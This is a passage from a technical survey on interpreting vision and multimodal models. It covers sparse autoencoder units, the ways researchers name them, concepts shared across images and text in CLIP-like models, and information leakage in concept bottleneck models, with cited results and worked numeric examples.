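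To continue the earlier example, let x = (2, −1) and b = 0, and let three units have the vectors (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0.6, 0.8), which the encoder also uses to compute the scores. The scores are 2, 1 and 0.4. With K = 2, TopK keeps the first two units and the decoder returns (2, −1) exactly. With K = 1, it returns (2, 0). TopK leaves the weights it keeps at full size, whereas the penalty shrank them to 1.5 and 0.5. The first SAEs used ReLU with a penalty of that kind, while most recent SAEs for multimodal models use TopK or a variant.

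The choice of K involves a trade-off. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on one CLIP model's activations for ImageNet photographs. The SAEs accounted for 31.3% of the variance with one active unit per image, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50. But when fewer units were active, each unit corresponded more closely to a single theme.

They measured this last property with a "monosemanticity score", the average similarity between pairs of images, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit. They computed the similarities with a different encoder, DINOv2. To check the score against human judgement, they showed people the top 16 images for each of two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Across 1,000 such questions, people picked the unit with the higher score 79% of the time. Agreement was close to chance (55.7%) when the two scores were nearly equal and reached 93.5% when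 they were far apart.

By this measure, the best original neuron in each layer scored 0.01, while the best SAE unit scored at least 0.57, even when the dictionary had no more units than the layer had coordinates. Sparsity therefore helps even without extra units. Comparing only the best units could exaggerate the improvement, but about 90% of the units in a dictionary of that size also scored higher than the original neurons. Typical scores rose until the dictionary had four times as many units as coordinates and then fell, although the number of high-scoring units kept growing.

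### Giving the units names

An SAE's units have no names, and there can be more than 100,000 of them. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) used a second, larger model to name them. They trained an SAE with 131,072 units, of which 256 are active at a time, on a late layer of LLaVA-NeXT-8B. For each unit, they found the five images, out of about 46,700, that activated it most, and blacked out every patch where the unit was not strongly active. They then gave the five masked images to a model with 72 billion parameters, which either described what the images had in common or replied that it could not.

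The researchers tested the names of 5,000 units by using a segmentation program to mark everything in the image that fitted each unit's name. They then calculated the intersection over union, which is the area shared by the marked region and the unit's active patches divided by the total area the two cover. The average was 0.20, against 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Names for materials scored highest, at 0.39, and names for colours lowest, at 0.10. Two experts accepted 75% of the 60 names they checked, while GPT-4o accepted 89% of the 600 it judged, so a model may be too lenient when it grades another model's work.

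Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, used the same model and SAE design and tried to improve the names. They thought the black masks removed too much context, so they also gave the naming model the question and answer that came with each image. They then asked for a second name based on the five texts that activated the unit most, with the active words marked. In both cases the model could reply that there was no concept.

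Of the first 5,000 units, Lanza and colleagues classified 2,291 as textual, 470 as visual and 132 as multimodal, leaving 2,107 without a name. A unit counted as multimodal if its two names had a cosine similarity above 0.8. A cut-off of 0.7 would have given 223 multimodal units, and a cut-off of 0.9 only 23. Repeating the procedure for the first 1,000 units with images from COCO reduced the number of named units from 743 to 603.

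To test the visual names, Lanza and colleagues used CLIP to compare each unit's images with all the names and checked where the unit's own name ranked. The unit's own name ranked first for 45% of the names, compared with 15% for Zhang and colleagues' method, and in the top five for 79%, compared with 31%. Results were similar with a second model, ALIGN.

These gains are partly due to naming fewer units. The older method named 1,391 of the 5,000 units from their images, while the new one gave a visual or multimodal label to 602. If the percentages apply to those totals, about 270 units now have a name that ranks first, compared with about 210 before. Ranking first is also easier when there are fewer names to compare. The two methods scored almost the same on a coarser test of whether a unit's images fitted a category such as "texture" or "object". Leaving doubtful units unnamed is still an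 improvement, because a wrong name is worse than none for someone who relies on the explanation.

Some of the problem is in the units themselves, not in how they are named. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) found in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* that units in an ordinary SAE tend to be active on scattered patches. In the LMM they studied, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a unit for a park bench was also active on the grass. An ordinary SAE treats every patch separately, so nothing in its training encourages a unit to cover a whole object. Liao and colleagues therefore divided each image into regions, grouping patches that are close together and that the model's attention links. They added two penalties to the training, one for units active in several regions and one for regions that use many units.

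At layer 15, the average overlap between a unit's active patches and its best-matching region rose from 0.516 to 0.594, and the SAE still explained more than 99% of the variance. However, the test regions were made in the same way as the training regions. The increase shows that the penalties had the intended effect, but it is weaker evidence than a match with objects outlined by people would be.

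Liao and colleagues also split the naming into two steps. A vision-language model describes each masked image separately, and a language model then looks for what the descriptions share. At layer 5, this gave a usable summary for 98.8% of units, compared with 66.4% when the vision-language model did both steps at once. But a usable summary may still be wrong. Lanza and colleagues left two fifths of their units unnamed, and some units quite possibly have no common theme.

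### Borrowing names from a text dictionary

Researchers have already trained large SAEs for several language models and named the units in them, at great expense. In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate that naming the units for one small model, Gemma-2-2B, takes about half a million requests to a language model. They asked whether the same SAEs could explain how an LMM processes images, since an LMM passes visual tokens through its language model too.

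In ordinary LMMs, the text SAE mostly reconstructed visual tokens badly. With Gemma language models, it did badly in the early layers and well only near the end, and with LLaMA-3.1-8B it did badly at every layer. Kravets and colleagues therefore added the text SAE's reconstruction error on visual tokens to the usual next-word prediction loss when training the connector. With DINOv2 as the encoder and Gemma-2-2B as the language model, this roughly tripled how often at least one of the three most active units had a name that fitted something in the image.

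To test whether the names meant the same thing for images as for text, they used the units' vectors to replace one object with another at the relevant patches, such as a cat with a dog. The model then described the new object in 87 of 100 images, and in 59 of those it added no false details. When the connector had ordinary training, the same procedure succeeded for only 3 images. The names seem to carry over to images, but only in a model trained for that purpose. The method cannot explain an existing LMM, and it cannot name visual concepts missing from the text dictionary.

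The study also showed that the patch that activates a unit most strongly may not contain the object the unit is named for. Kravets and colleagues took units with names such as "cat" and checked whether the visual token that activated the unit most was inside the box around the cat. It was in 93% of cases with DINOv2 as the encoder, but only 20% with CLIP. Larger language models improved CLIP's result, though it stayed well below DINOv2's. CLIP is trained to summarize the whole image, so a patch of background may carry information about an animal elsewhere in the picture. LLaVA-NeXT also has a CLIP encoder. If its patches behave the same way, the masks used to name its units may sometimes hide the object that the unit responds to.

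### Accurate reconstruction, uncertain concepts

Chiaburu and colleagues found that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately, as it is trained to do, even when its units' names are poor predictors of their activations. They trained three types of SAE on the patch activations of three image encoders, with three sets of photographs. All 27 combinations accounted for 89–99% of the variance in the activations. In their naming test, a language model predicted a unit's activations from its name, and the average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. The type of SAE made a large difference. TopK, the type used in most of the studies above, scored at most 0.16, while matching pursuit, which picks units one at a time to fit what is still unexplained, scored between 0.28 and 0.43.

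The units may be somewhat better than these numbers indicate, because the captions that the language model works from lose visual detail and most of the names it produced were rather generic. Shuffling the captions brought the correlation down to about zero, so the captions did carry some information. Only sixteen people did the same task, and for only two units. Their scores correlated with the language model's at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). Chiaburu and colleagues also cite several studies that found SAE concepts to be unstable.

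Human ratings suggest that the units are more interpretable than the low correlations imply, but that SAEs add less. Rajaram and colleagues showed expert raters the inputs that most activated an SAE unit or a neuron in LLaVA-NeXT. The raters found both highly interpretable, and the SAE units only slightly more so. These ratings can be high despite the low correlations because the raters only had to see a pattern in the strongest examples, whereas the language model also had to predict how active the unit would be on randomly chosen images. The bulldog concept would probably have passed the raters' test, since its top photographs do look like bulldogs and toy dogs, but someone relying on its name would have been wrong about half of the photographs that activated it.

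## Concepts shared by images and text

Lanza and colleagues counted a unit as multimodal if its image-based and text-based names were similar. But names are only indirect evidence, because a naming model may give similar names to different things. Under a stricter definition, a multimodal concept is a single unit that responds to the same content whether it appears in an image or in text. A unit for redness would be active for a photograph of a red ball and for the caption "a red ball", and inactive for photographs or captions of blue balls.

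Two other arrangements are easy to confuse with a shared concept. A dictionary might have one unit for red things in pictures and another for red things in captions, which are active together on matching inputs. Researchers can match the two afterwards, but they remain separate vectors, so editing one doesn't change the other. Or a unit might be active for every picture regardless of what it shows, in which case it detects only the modality (the kind of input).

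### Measuring whether a unit is shared

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, use a modality score:

modality score = (mean activation on images) / (mean activation on images + mean activation on texts)

A unit with a mean activation of 0.3 on images and 0.1 on texts scores 0.75. A score of 1 means that only images activate the unit, and a score of 0 means that only texts do. A unit that responded to pictures of dogs and captions about trains could score 0.5, so that score is not enough to meet the strict definition.

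*Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) adapts Pach and colleagues' monosemanticity score to compare the images that activate a unit with the texts that activate it, instead of comparing images with one another. This "multimodal monosemanticity score" would be low for the dog-and-train unit, and it is zero for a unit that is active in only one modality.

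To find matched single-modality units, Papadimitriou and colleagues calculate a "bridge score" for every pair of units. The score is how strongly the two units are active together (one on an image, the other on its caption) multiplied by the cosine similarity between their vectors. To find modality detectors, they use each unit's vector as a linear classifier to separate images from texts. An accuracy near 1 means the vector points along the difference between the modalities, and an accuracy of 0.5 means the vector is unrelated to that difference.

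### Most units respond to one modality

CLIP's training makes an image more similar to its own caption than to other captions, but does not require the two vectors to coincide. Images and texts occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, found that one CLIP model's average image embedding and average caption embedding were 0.82 apart on the COCO dataset, where every embedding has length 1. The same model still picked the right partner out of 256 candidates 71% of the time. The gap is compatible with accurate matching because moving all captions by the same vector adds the same amount to an image's dot product with each of them, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

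Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2 embeddings of COCO images and captions. For all four models, the modality scores clustered at 0 and 1. Some units scored near 0.5, but almost all of the total activation came from units that respond to one modality. They also varied the SAEs' training data from five images per text to five texts per image. This changed the number of image and text units, but the most active units stayed much the same, so an unbalanced dataset does not explain the split between modalities.

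Most of these units are not modality detectors. The most active ones often separate images from texts with an accuracy close to 1, but many others barely separate the two, even though only images or only texts activate them. These units represent content, and the bridge score links them across modalities, often many to many. For instance, it links an image unit for surfboards to a cluster of text units for related descriptions.

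### Why reconstruction favours a split

An SAE's training objective doesn't reward using the same unit for a concept in an image and in its caption. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that using separate units can even lower the reconstruction error. They assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts in the same amounts, but that concept i may have a direction φᵢ in image embeddings and a different direction ψᵢ in text embeddings. If the SAE has at least two units per concept, and concepts are so rare that two hardly ever occur together, the reconstruction error is lowest when every φᵢ and every ψᵢ has its own unit.

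For a single concept with φ = (1, 0) and ψ = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine between the two vectors is 0.6. An SAE with two units reconstructs both exactly. With one unit, the best direction is halfway between them, about (0.89, 0.45), and the reconstruction loses 20% of the squared length of each. Using two units is also no less sparse, since the image activates one and the caption activates the other.

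A smaller dictionary would force some directions to share a unit, but Lee, Kwon and colleagues show that the SAE then tends to group directions by angle rather than meaning. It may put two different concepts with similar directions in one unit while keeping the two versions of "red" in separate units.

Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a second cause, which can operate even when a concept has a single direction. Suppose a TopK SAE keeps the 20 most active units for each input, and the unit for redness typically ranks 15th for pictures of red things and 25th for captions about them. The unit will then look like an image unit because the SAE usually drops it for captions, even though its vector fits both.

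### Pushing pairs towards the same units

Kaushik and colleagues change the objective. They train the SAE on matching pairs and add a penalty on the image's weights z and the caption's weights w:

λ · Σᵢ √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²)

If the image activates unit 1 with weight 1 and the caption activates unit 2 with weight 1, the sum is 2. If both activate unit 1, the sum is √2, or about 1.41, so sharing a unit gives a lower sum. In the full method, each training step also hides a random fifth of the units, the same ones for the image and the caption, so that both can activate only units from the same remaining set.

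They also prove that a less divided dictionary exists if a completely split dictionary of p vectors reconstructs n pairs exactly, with K non-negative weights per embedding, and the two embeddings in each pair have a positive dot product. This dot product is a weighted sum of dot products between image vectors and text vectors, so at least one image vector and one text vector point partly in the same direction. They divide that text vector into a part along the image vector and a remainder, and add the remainder to the dictionary as a new vector. In the example above, ψ = 0.6·φ + 0.8·(0, 1), so the caption now activates φ's unit with weight 0.6 and a new unit with weight 0.8.

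Repeating this for every pair gives a dictionary of p + n vectors, with at most K + 1 weights per embedding, in which every image shares at least one unit with its caption. This guarantee is weak because the construction may add one vector per training pair, which means millions for a large dataset, and the shared unit need not stand for the same concept in both. For example, an image vector for "surfboard" and a text vector for "sea" would suffice if their cosine were high enough.

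The experiments are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues trained SAEs with 8,192 units on CLIP embeddings, then classified images by comparing the SAE weights of images and class names instead of their embeddings. This can only work if images and class names activate the same units. Accuracy rose from 30.3% with an ordinary SAE to 37.3% with the full method on ImageNet, and from 65.7% to 84.2% on the easier CIFAR-10 dataset. CLIP's embeddings reach 68.6% on ImageNet and 91.6% on CIFAR-10, so the weights still lose much of what the modalities share.

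With COCO as training data, the ordinary SAE had 5,364 units that were active in both modalities, and the full method had 6,909. Kaushik and colleagues counted a unit as active in a modality if even one of 10,000 test inputs activated it. A unit that responds to a thousand images and one caption therefore counts as active in both, although its modality score would be close to 1. For this reason, the first number need not contradict the finding that most units respond to one modality.

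Units shared by images and text are also easier to name. A common method is to name a unit with the word whose text embedding is closest to the unit's vector, which works badly if the vector only fits images. When Kaushik and colleagues examined which concepts a classifier for blonde hair relied on, the ordinary SAE's list included "cactus" and "heron". The group-sparse SAE's list included "blonde woman" and "blond girl", which point to a known correlation between blonde hair and gender in that dataset.

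### Sparse CLIP

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes CLIP's own output sparse, without a separate SAE. It adds a ReLU after the last projection and widens that projection 72 times, from 768 to 55,296 coordinates. It cites a proof that contrastive training with non-negative outputs is equivalent to non-negative matrix factorisation. In small trials, the ReLU reduced accuracy at the usual width and helped only when the output was wider.

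Qin and colleagues trained their main model on 2.2 billion image–text pairs, and on average only 0.66% of its coordinates are active for an input. It averaged 75.6% on six classification tests, against 75.1% for a dense CLIP model, but scored lower on ImageNet itself (77.1% against 78.0%). The drop was larger in retrieval, where it ranked a correct caption first for 59.9% of COCO images, against 62.7% for the dense model. A still sparser version reached only 57.0%. They suspect that the sparse models mostly capture the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions usually mention several subjects.

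Qin and colleagues used the same modality score as Papadimitriou and colleagues and found that the units were predominantly multimodal, even after only 1% of the training. They plot the distribution but give no percentage. Examples suggest that the images and words that activate a unit usually match in content too, but sometimes only loosely. A "British" unit responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, while the words that activate it most are largely names of cities.

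The images that activate a Sparse CLIP unit were also more alike than those that activate a unit in either of two published SAEs. Their average similarity on ImageNet was 0.55 to 0.56, compared with 0.52 for both SAEs and 0.49 for the whole dataset. This comparison is not quite fair to SAEs, because one was trained on a smaller CLIP model. The more important limitation is that Sparse CLIP is a new model, so its units describe its own computation and, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge, do not carry over directly to the CLIP models people already use.

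### One concept, two directions

For those existing models, group-sparse training assumes that one vector can represent a concept in both modalities. Lee, Kwon and colleagues tested this by training one SAE on images and another on texts. They then matched image units with text units that tend to be active on the same image-text pairs, and measured the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between their vectors. If images and text shared one direction for a concept, the distance should be close to zero.

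For pairs of image and text units whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.6, the mean distance was 0.56, which corresponds to an angle of about 64 degrees. When SAEs were trained twice on the same modality from different random starting points, the mean distance was 0.17, so unstable training explains only part of the distance between image and text units. A second test, which did not rely on correlations, used 65 kinds of object labelled in COCO. For each kind, the researchers picked the image unit and the text unit that best indicated the object, and the mean distance between the two was 0.51. Results were similar for larger versions of the models.

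The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. When Lee, Kwon and colleagues kept only pairs in which both units were among the 5% most reproducible, the mean distance fell from 0.56 to 0.27. Some of the original distance may therefore come from units that the SAEs did not recover reliably. Alternatively, common concepts, which SAEs recover most reliably, may really be better aligned. The researchers point out that contrastive training puts more pressure on concepts that occur often.

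They also argue that the modality gap by itself proves that some directions differ between images and text, since an image and its caption would otherwise have identical embeddings. This follows only if the image and caption contain exactly the same concepts. A photograph of a red ball also shows the floor, the light and the edge of the frame, so its embedding could differ from the caption's even if redness had the same direction in images and text.

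### Whether a penalty finds shared units or creates them

Dhimoïla and colleagues attribute the modality gap to content that belongs to only one modality. They assume that a shared concept has the same average squared activation in images and in texts, which they call "Iso-Energy". To favour such concepts, they train a matching-pursuit SAE with a small reward for giving an image and its caption similar concept activations.

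On six CLIP-like models, this changed the reconstruction very little but made the units easier to sort. Most were active in both modalities. A few very active ones responded to a single modality and behaved like constant offsets, and others responded to features such as bad cropping in images or patterns typical of names. When Dhimoïla and colleagues removed all single-modality units and rebuilt the embeddings from the rest, images and texts overlapped almost completely. An older method, which shifts the image and text embeddings so that their averages match, had left them well apart.

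If the removed units held no shared content, retrieval should hardly change. Recall fell by 0.02 or less for five of the six models, but by 0.125 for the original, smaller CLIP model, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that shared units carry all of the alignment. On that model, recall fell by only 0.05 with an ordinary TopK SAE with no reward, and by 0.22 with the unrewarded matching-pursuit SAE used in the main comparison. Part of the advantage in that comparison may therefore come from the choice of baseline. The assumption that shared concepts are similarly active for images and text is also doubtful for some concepts. Many photographs show a sky that their captions don't mention, so "sky" could be shared and still be more active for images.

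The reward could create shared units that the model doesn't have. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked this on artificial data with known concepts. When the two modalities used different directions, the SAEs with and without the reward recovered the true activations about equally well (0.81 and 0.83, where 1 is perfect). When the directions were practically the same, the SAE without the reward still split them and scored 0.29, while the SAE with the reward scored 0.52. A weak reward therefore seems to help when the modalities share directions and do little harm when they don't, though 0.52 is far from full recovery.

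A strong reward does create them. Lee, Kwon and colleagues prove that, for a single concept whose two directions have cosine ρ, the reward leaves two separate units as long as its weight is below 2(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Above that, the best solution is one unit halfway between the directions. With ρ = 0.6 the threshold is 0.5, and the merged unit loses the 20% calculated earlier. The group-sparse penalty has a similar threshold, and if it is very strong it switches both units off. Dhimoïla and colleagues found another failure on real embeddings when they made their reward about ten times stronger than usual. Some units became active for every input, so they made images and captions look alike without representing anything.

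Lee, Kwon and colleagues propose using separate SAEs for images and texts, then matching their units one to one by how often they are active together. They compared this method with both penalties on CLIP embeddings, using the same total number of parameters. The last column counts the kinds of object whose best image unit and best text unit were the same or, with two SAEs, a matched pair.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy | Objects matched, of 65 |
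|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% | 16 |
| One SAE, Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% | 18 |
| One SAE, group-sparse penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% | 5 |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% | 29 |

The group-sparse penalty improves classification but worsens reconstruction, and for 60 of the 65 objects the best unit for pictures differed from the best unit for captions. So much of the sharing it produces does not follow the concepts that people label. Matching units afterwards did best on retrieval with 32 active units. With 64, the group-sparse SAE was slightly ahead at ranking a correct caption first and far ahead on ImageNet (33.0% against 19.3%). Even the best method matched fewer than half of the objects. A looser form of matching, which lets each image unit correspond to a mixture of text units, retrieved better still, which is consistent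 with the many-to-many links found with the bridge score.

Part of the disagreement is about how to describe the same embeddings. Any two directions can be written as φ = m + r and ψ = m − r, where m is their average and r is half their difference. A dictionary can contain φ and ψ, or it can contain a shared unit m and a correction r that is added for images and subtracted for texts. Both reproduce the embeddings exactly, just as redness and size did no better than p and q. If r were the same for every concept, one modality unit could supply all the corrections, and the second dictionary would be simpler. If every concept has its own r, the first dictionary needs fewer active units. Measuring how much of r the concepts share would help decide between the two accounts.

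Lee, Kwon and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.5 between the image and text directions for labelled objects. At that cosine, a single merged unit would keep roughly three quarters of the squared length of each direction, which may be enough for searching images by concept. But two matched units are safer for someone who wants to know what an existing CLIP model represents, because the merged vector matches neither the image direction nor the text direction.

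## Models that predict through named concepts

Researchers who learn a dictionary of vectors from a trained model have to name the vectors afterwards, and they often cannot. In a concept bottleneck model (CBM), developers choose a list of named concepts first. The model scores each input on those concepts and makes its prediction from the scores alone.

### From scores to an answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived an older idea in the form that most later work uses. A network g turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and a simpler function f turns the scores into a prediction:

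ŷ = f(g(x))

Usually f is a linear layer, which gives each class a weighted sum of the concept scores and picks the class with the largest sum. Suppose a model has to tell birds from bats using three concepts, with scores from 0 to 1 and these made-up weights:

| Concept | Weight for "bird" | Weight for "bat" | Score for one photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| has wings | 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| has feathers | 3 | −3 | 0.7 |
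| has fur | −2 | 3 | 0.6 |

The sum for "bird" is 1(0.9) + 3(0.7) − 2(0.6) = 1.8, and the sum for "bat" is 2(0.9) − 3(0.7) + 3(0.6) = 1.5, so the model answers "bird". The separate terms explain why, since feathers added 2.1 to "bird" and subtracted 2.1 from "bat". A user who can see that the animal has no feathers can set that score to 0, which changes the sums to −0.3 and 3.6 and the answer to "bat".

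Koh and colleagues tried this on knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The X-ray model scored ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and graded arthritis from 0 to 3. Its typical error was 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of a similar network trained without concept labels. The bird model scored 112 attributes, such as wing colour, and chose among the 200 species of the CUB dataset. It misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for a similar network trained without concept labels. To simulate a user correcting the models, the researchers replaced predicted concepts with the labels in the dataset. Correcting two concepts reduced the X-ray model's error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

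How much corrections help depends on how the model is trained. Developers can train f separately from g, using the true concept labels, or train f and g together with a weight for how much concept accuracy matters. Separate training gave the best X-ray results once all ten concepts were correct, but slightly worse results without corrections. When Koh and colleagues trained f and g together and gave the concepts very little weight, correcting the concepts made the predictions slightly worse. They also note that their bird results are optimistic, because they gave all birds of a species the same attributes and assumed a user who never makes mistakes.

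Correcting a concept's score changes only a value inside the model. If swelling accompanies arthritis without causing it, correcting the score for swelling can still improve the diagnosis, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the patient. A CBM can therefore be useful without representing any causal relation between its concepts and its answer. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) distinguishes such corrections from edits to the input that make the concept appear or disappear.

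### Foundation models as annotators

The original CBM needs a label for every concept in every training image. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found ways to get these labels from foundation models instead of people.

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked the language model GPT-3 for the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed concepts that were too long, too close to a class name or to one another, or absent from the training images. CLIP then scored every image against every remaining concept. The researchers trained a linear layer on top of an existing network so that each of the layer's outputs followed CLIP's score for one concept. A sparse final layer, with 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class, predicted the class from these outputs. On ImageNet, the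 model used 4,505 concepts and reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

LaBo, another method from 2023, also takes its concepts from a language model but feeds CLIP's scores directly into the final layer. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) objected in *VLG-CBM* that such models often assign concepts to an image that it does not show. Some concepts, such as "loud music", cannot appear in any image. Their method uses an object detector, Grounding DINO, to draw a box around each concept it finds. The method removes concepts that the detector never finds and labels each remaining concept as present or absent in each image.

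These labels are flawed because the detector looks only for concepts that the language model proposed for the image's class. If "tail" is on the list for dogs but not for cats, every cat counts as having no tail. The concept labels therefore depend partly on the class, so a model that learns them well also learns something about the class.

### Leakage

Concept scores leak when they carry information about the answer that is not part of the concepts they name. Suppose a model has only the concept "has wings" and must sort equal numbers of birds, bats and dogs. From a truthful yes or no it can recognise the dogs but can only guess between birds and bats, so it can be right at most two thirds of the time. Now let the model score birds at 0.9, bats at 0.7 and dogs at 0.1. Every score is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But for a score s, a linear layer can compute

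dog = 0, bat = 10s − 4, bird = 20s − 12

At s = 0.7, the totals for "dog", "bat" and "bird" are 0, 3 and 2. At s = 0.9 they are 0, 5 and 6, and at s = 0.1 only the total for "dog" is not negative. The model classifies every animal correctly because the score for wings encodes which animal it is, not just whether it has wings. "It has wings" is true of the bat but doesn't explain why the model preferred "bat" to "bird". Correcting the score can also cause an error. If a user raises the bat's score from 0.7 to 1, because bats do have wings, the totals become 0, 6 and 8, and the model answers "bird".

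*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the accuracy a model has beyond the best that the true concepts allow, which is 33 percentage points here. A second measure, concept-to-label leakage (CTL), uses mutual information, written I, which is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty H about another:

CTL = max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))

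In the example, the score removes all uncertainty about the class and the true concept removes 58% of it, so CTL is 0.42.

Real models can leak even more. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri et al., 2026) evaluated CBMs on PartImageNet, which has labels for 40 object parts and 158 classes. A classifier that received the true part labels reached only about 12% accuracy. CBMs with continuous scores reached 71–75%, close to an ordinary network's 77%, while predicting the parts with 98–99% accuracy. Most of their success must therefore come from information that the part labels do not contain. CBMs that reduce each score to yes or no reached just 9–10%. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each score also suggest leakage, since only 11–23% of the highlighting fell on the part in question, depending on the model and the heatmap method.

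Leakage does not even require training the concept layer. Srivastava and colleagues consider an embedding with d coordinates and a layer of k "concepts" whose vectors are random. They prove that a linear layer on these random scores can imitate any linear classifier w on the embedding with an expected squared error of at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

where λ_max is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction. The error vanishes because d random dot products are almost certain to determine the whole embedding, so the final layer can undo the random one. High accuracy with thousands of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean anything. Srivastava and colleagues propose comparing models when each class may use only about five concepts on average, and under this limit their model beat the earlier ones by at least 4 percentage points. *Concept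 Flow Models* (2026) instead splits the classification into a tree of smaller decisions with separate concepts. Random concepts then have to be more numerous by a factor equal to the number of decisions.

Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the images and retrain the model, so that any remaining accuracy cannot come from the concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) includes this test and one that compares a model's own scores with true ones. It concludes that the label-free CBM leaks strongly through its continuous scores.

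Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that developers should not eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are almost always incomplete, he says, so a model without leakage will be inaccurate, as the yes-or-no models were on PartImageNet. He proposes letting the extra information through but keeping it separate from the named concepts, and training the model to answer correctly when a user sets all the concepts to their true values. He tested this on CUB with only 22 named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. The model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for a CBM designed not to leak, and still improved when he corrected its concepts. The two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five most heavily weighted concepts for each class, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the non-leaky CBM.

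This is good evidence that leakage need not spoil corrections, but it is a weaker defence of the explanations. The non-leaky model's predictions depend only on its 22 concepts, so a list of their contributions is complete. The leaky model gains 26 points from unnamed activations, and a user looking at one prediction cannot see what those activations represent.

### Expert labels against machine labels

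If a foundation model labels the concepts, its mistakes can pass into the CBM. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of these mistakes. They gave every model the same list of concepts, taken from three datasets with human labels, so that differences would not come from the choice of concepts. In Shapes3D, which has computer-drawn objects and 42 concepts, the task is to detect a red pill shape. In CelebA, which has photographs of celebrities and 39 concepts such as hair colour, the task is to predict the gender label. The third dataset is CUB.

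The foundation models' labels varied greatly in quality. On CUB, Grounding DINO made few false detections and missed few concepts, with a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.90. On CelebA, the best annotator was LLaVA, with 0.69 and 0.67. On Shapes3D, even CLIP, which the researchers rated best, had only 0.32 and 0.30, possibly because its training data included few such images.

The researchers then compared a CBM trained on expert labels with LaBo, the label-free CBM, VLG-CBM, and a "naïve" CBM trained on LLaVA's yes-or-no answers. To measure leakage, they ranked the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer. They added concepts one at a time, starting with the least correlated, and compared how well a linear classifier could predict the answer from the model's concept scores and from the true values. The leakage score, from 0 to 1, averages the advantage of the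 model's scores over the true values. Disentanglement is 1 if each concept score predicts only one true concept and 0 if it predicts all of them equally. Task F1 combines precision and recall for the final answer.

| Dataset | Model | Task F1 | Concept accuracy | Leakage | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Expert labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| | Naïve | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
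| | LaBo | 0.76 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| CelebA | Expert labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| | Naïve | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.39 |
| | LaBo | 0.97 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| | Label-free | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| CUB | Expert labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| | Naïve | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
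| | LaBo | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| | Label-free | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| | VLG-CBM | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.60 |

Concept accuracy here is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 normally means chance. Some values are as low as 0.17, so the column appears to use a different scale and is best used only to compare the models with one another.

On Shapes3D, the label-free model answered almost perfectly, but its concepts were poor and it leaked a lot. Models can also get right answers from wrong concepts without leakage, through "reasoning shortcuts", which a later section covers. Expert labels gave the best concept accuracy and disentanglement on all three datasets, but they did not prevent leakage, and on CUB the expert-trained CBM leaked the most.

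The very low leakage of the other models on CUB is less reassuring than it looks, because the measure counts only information beyond what the true concepts provide, and on CUB the true attributes provide a lot. The label-free model identifies species almost as well as the expert-trained one, though its concept scores are far less accurate. Those scores must therefore carry information about the species under the wrong concept names, yet the model's measured leakage is only 0.01.

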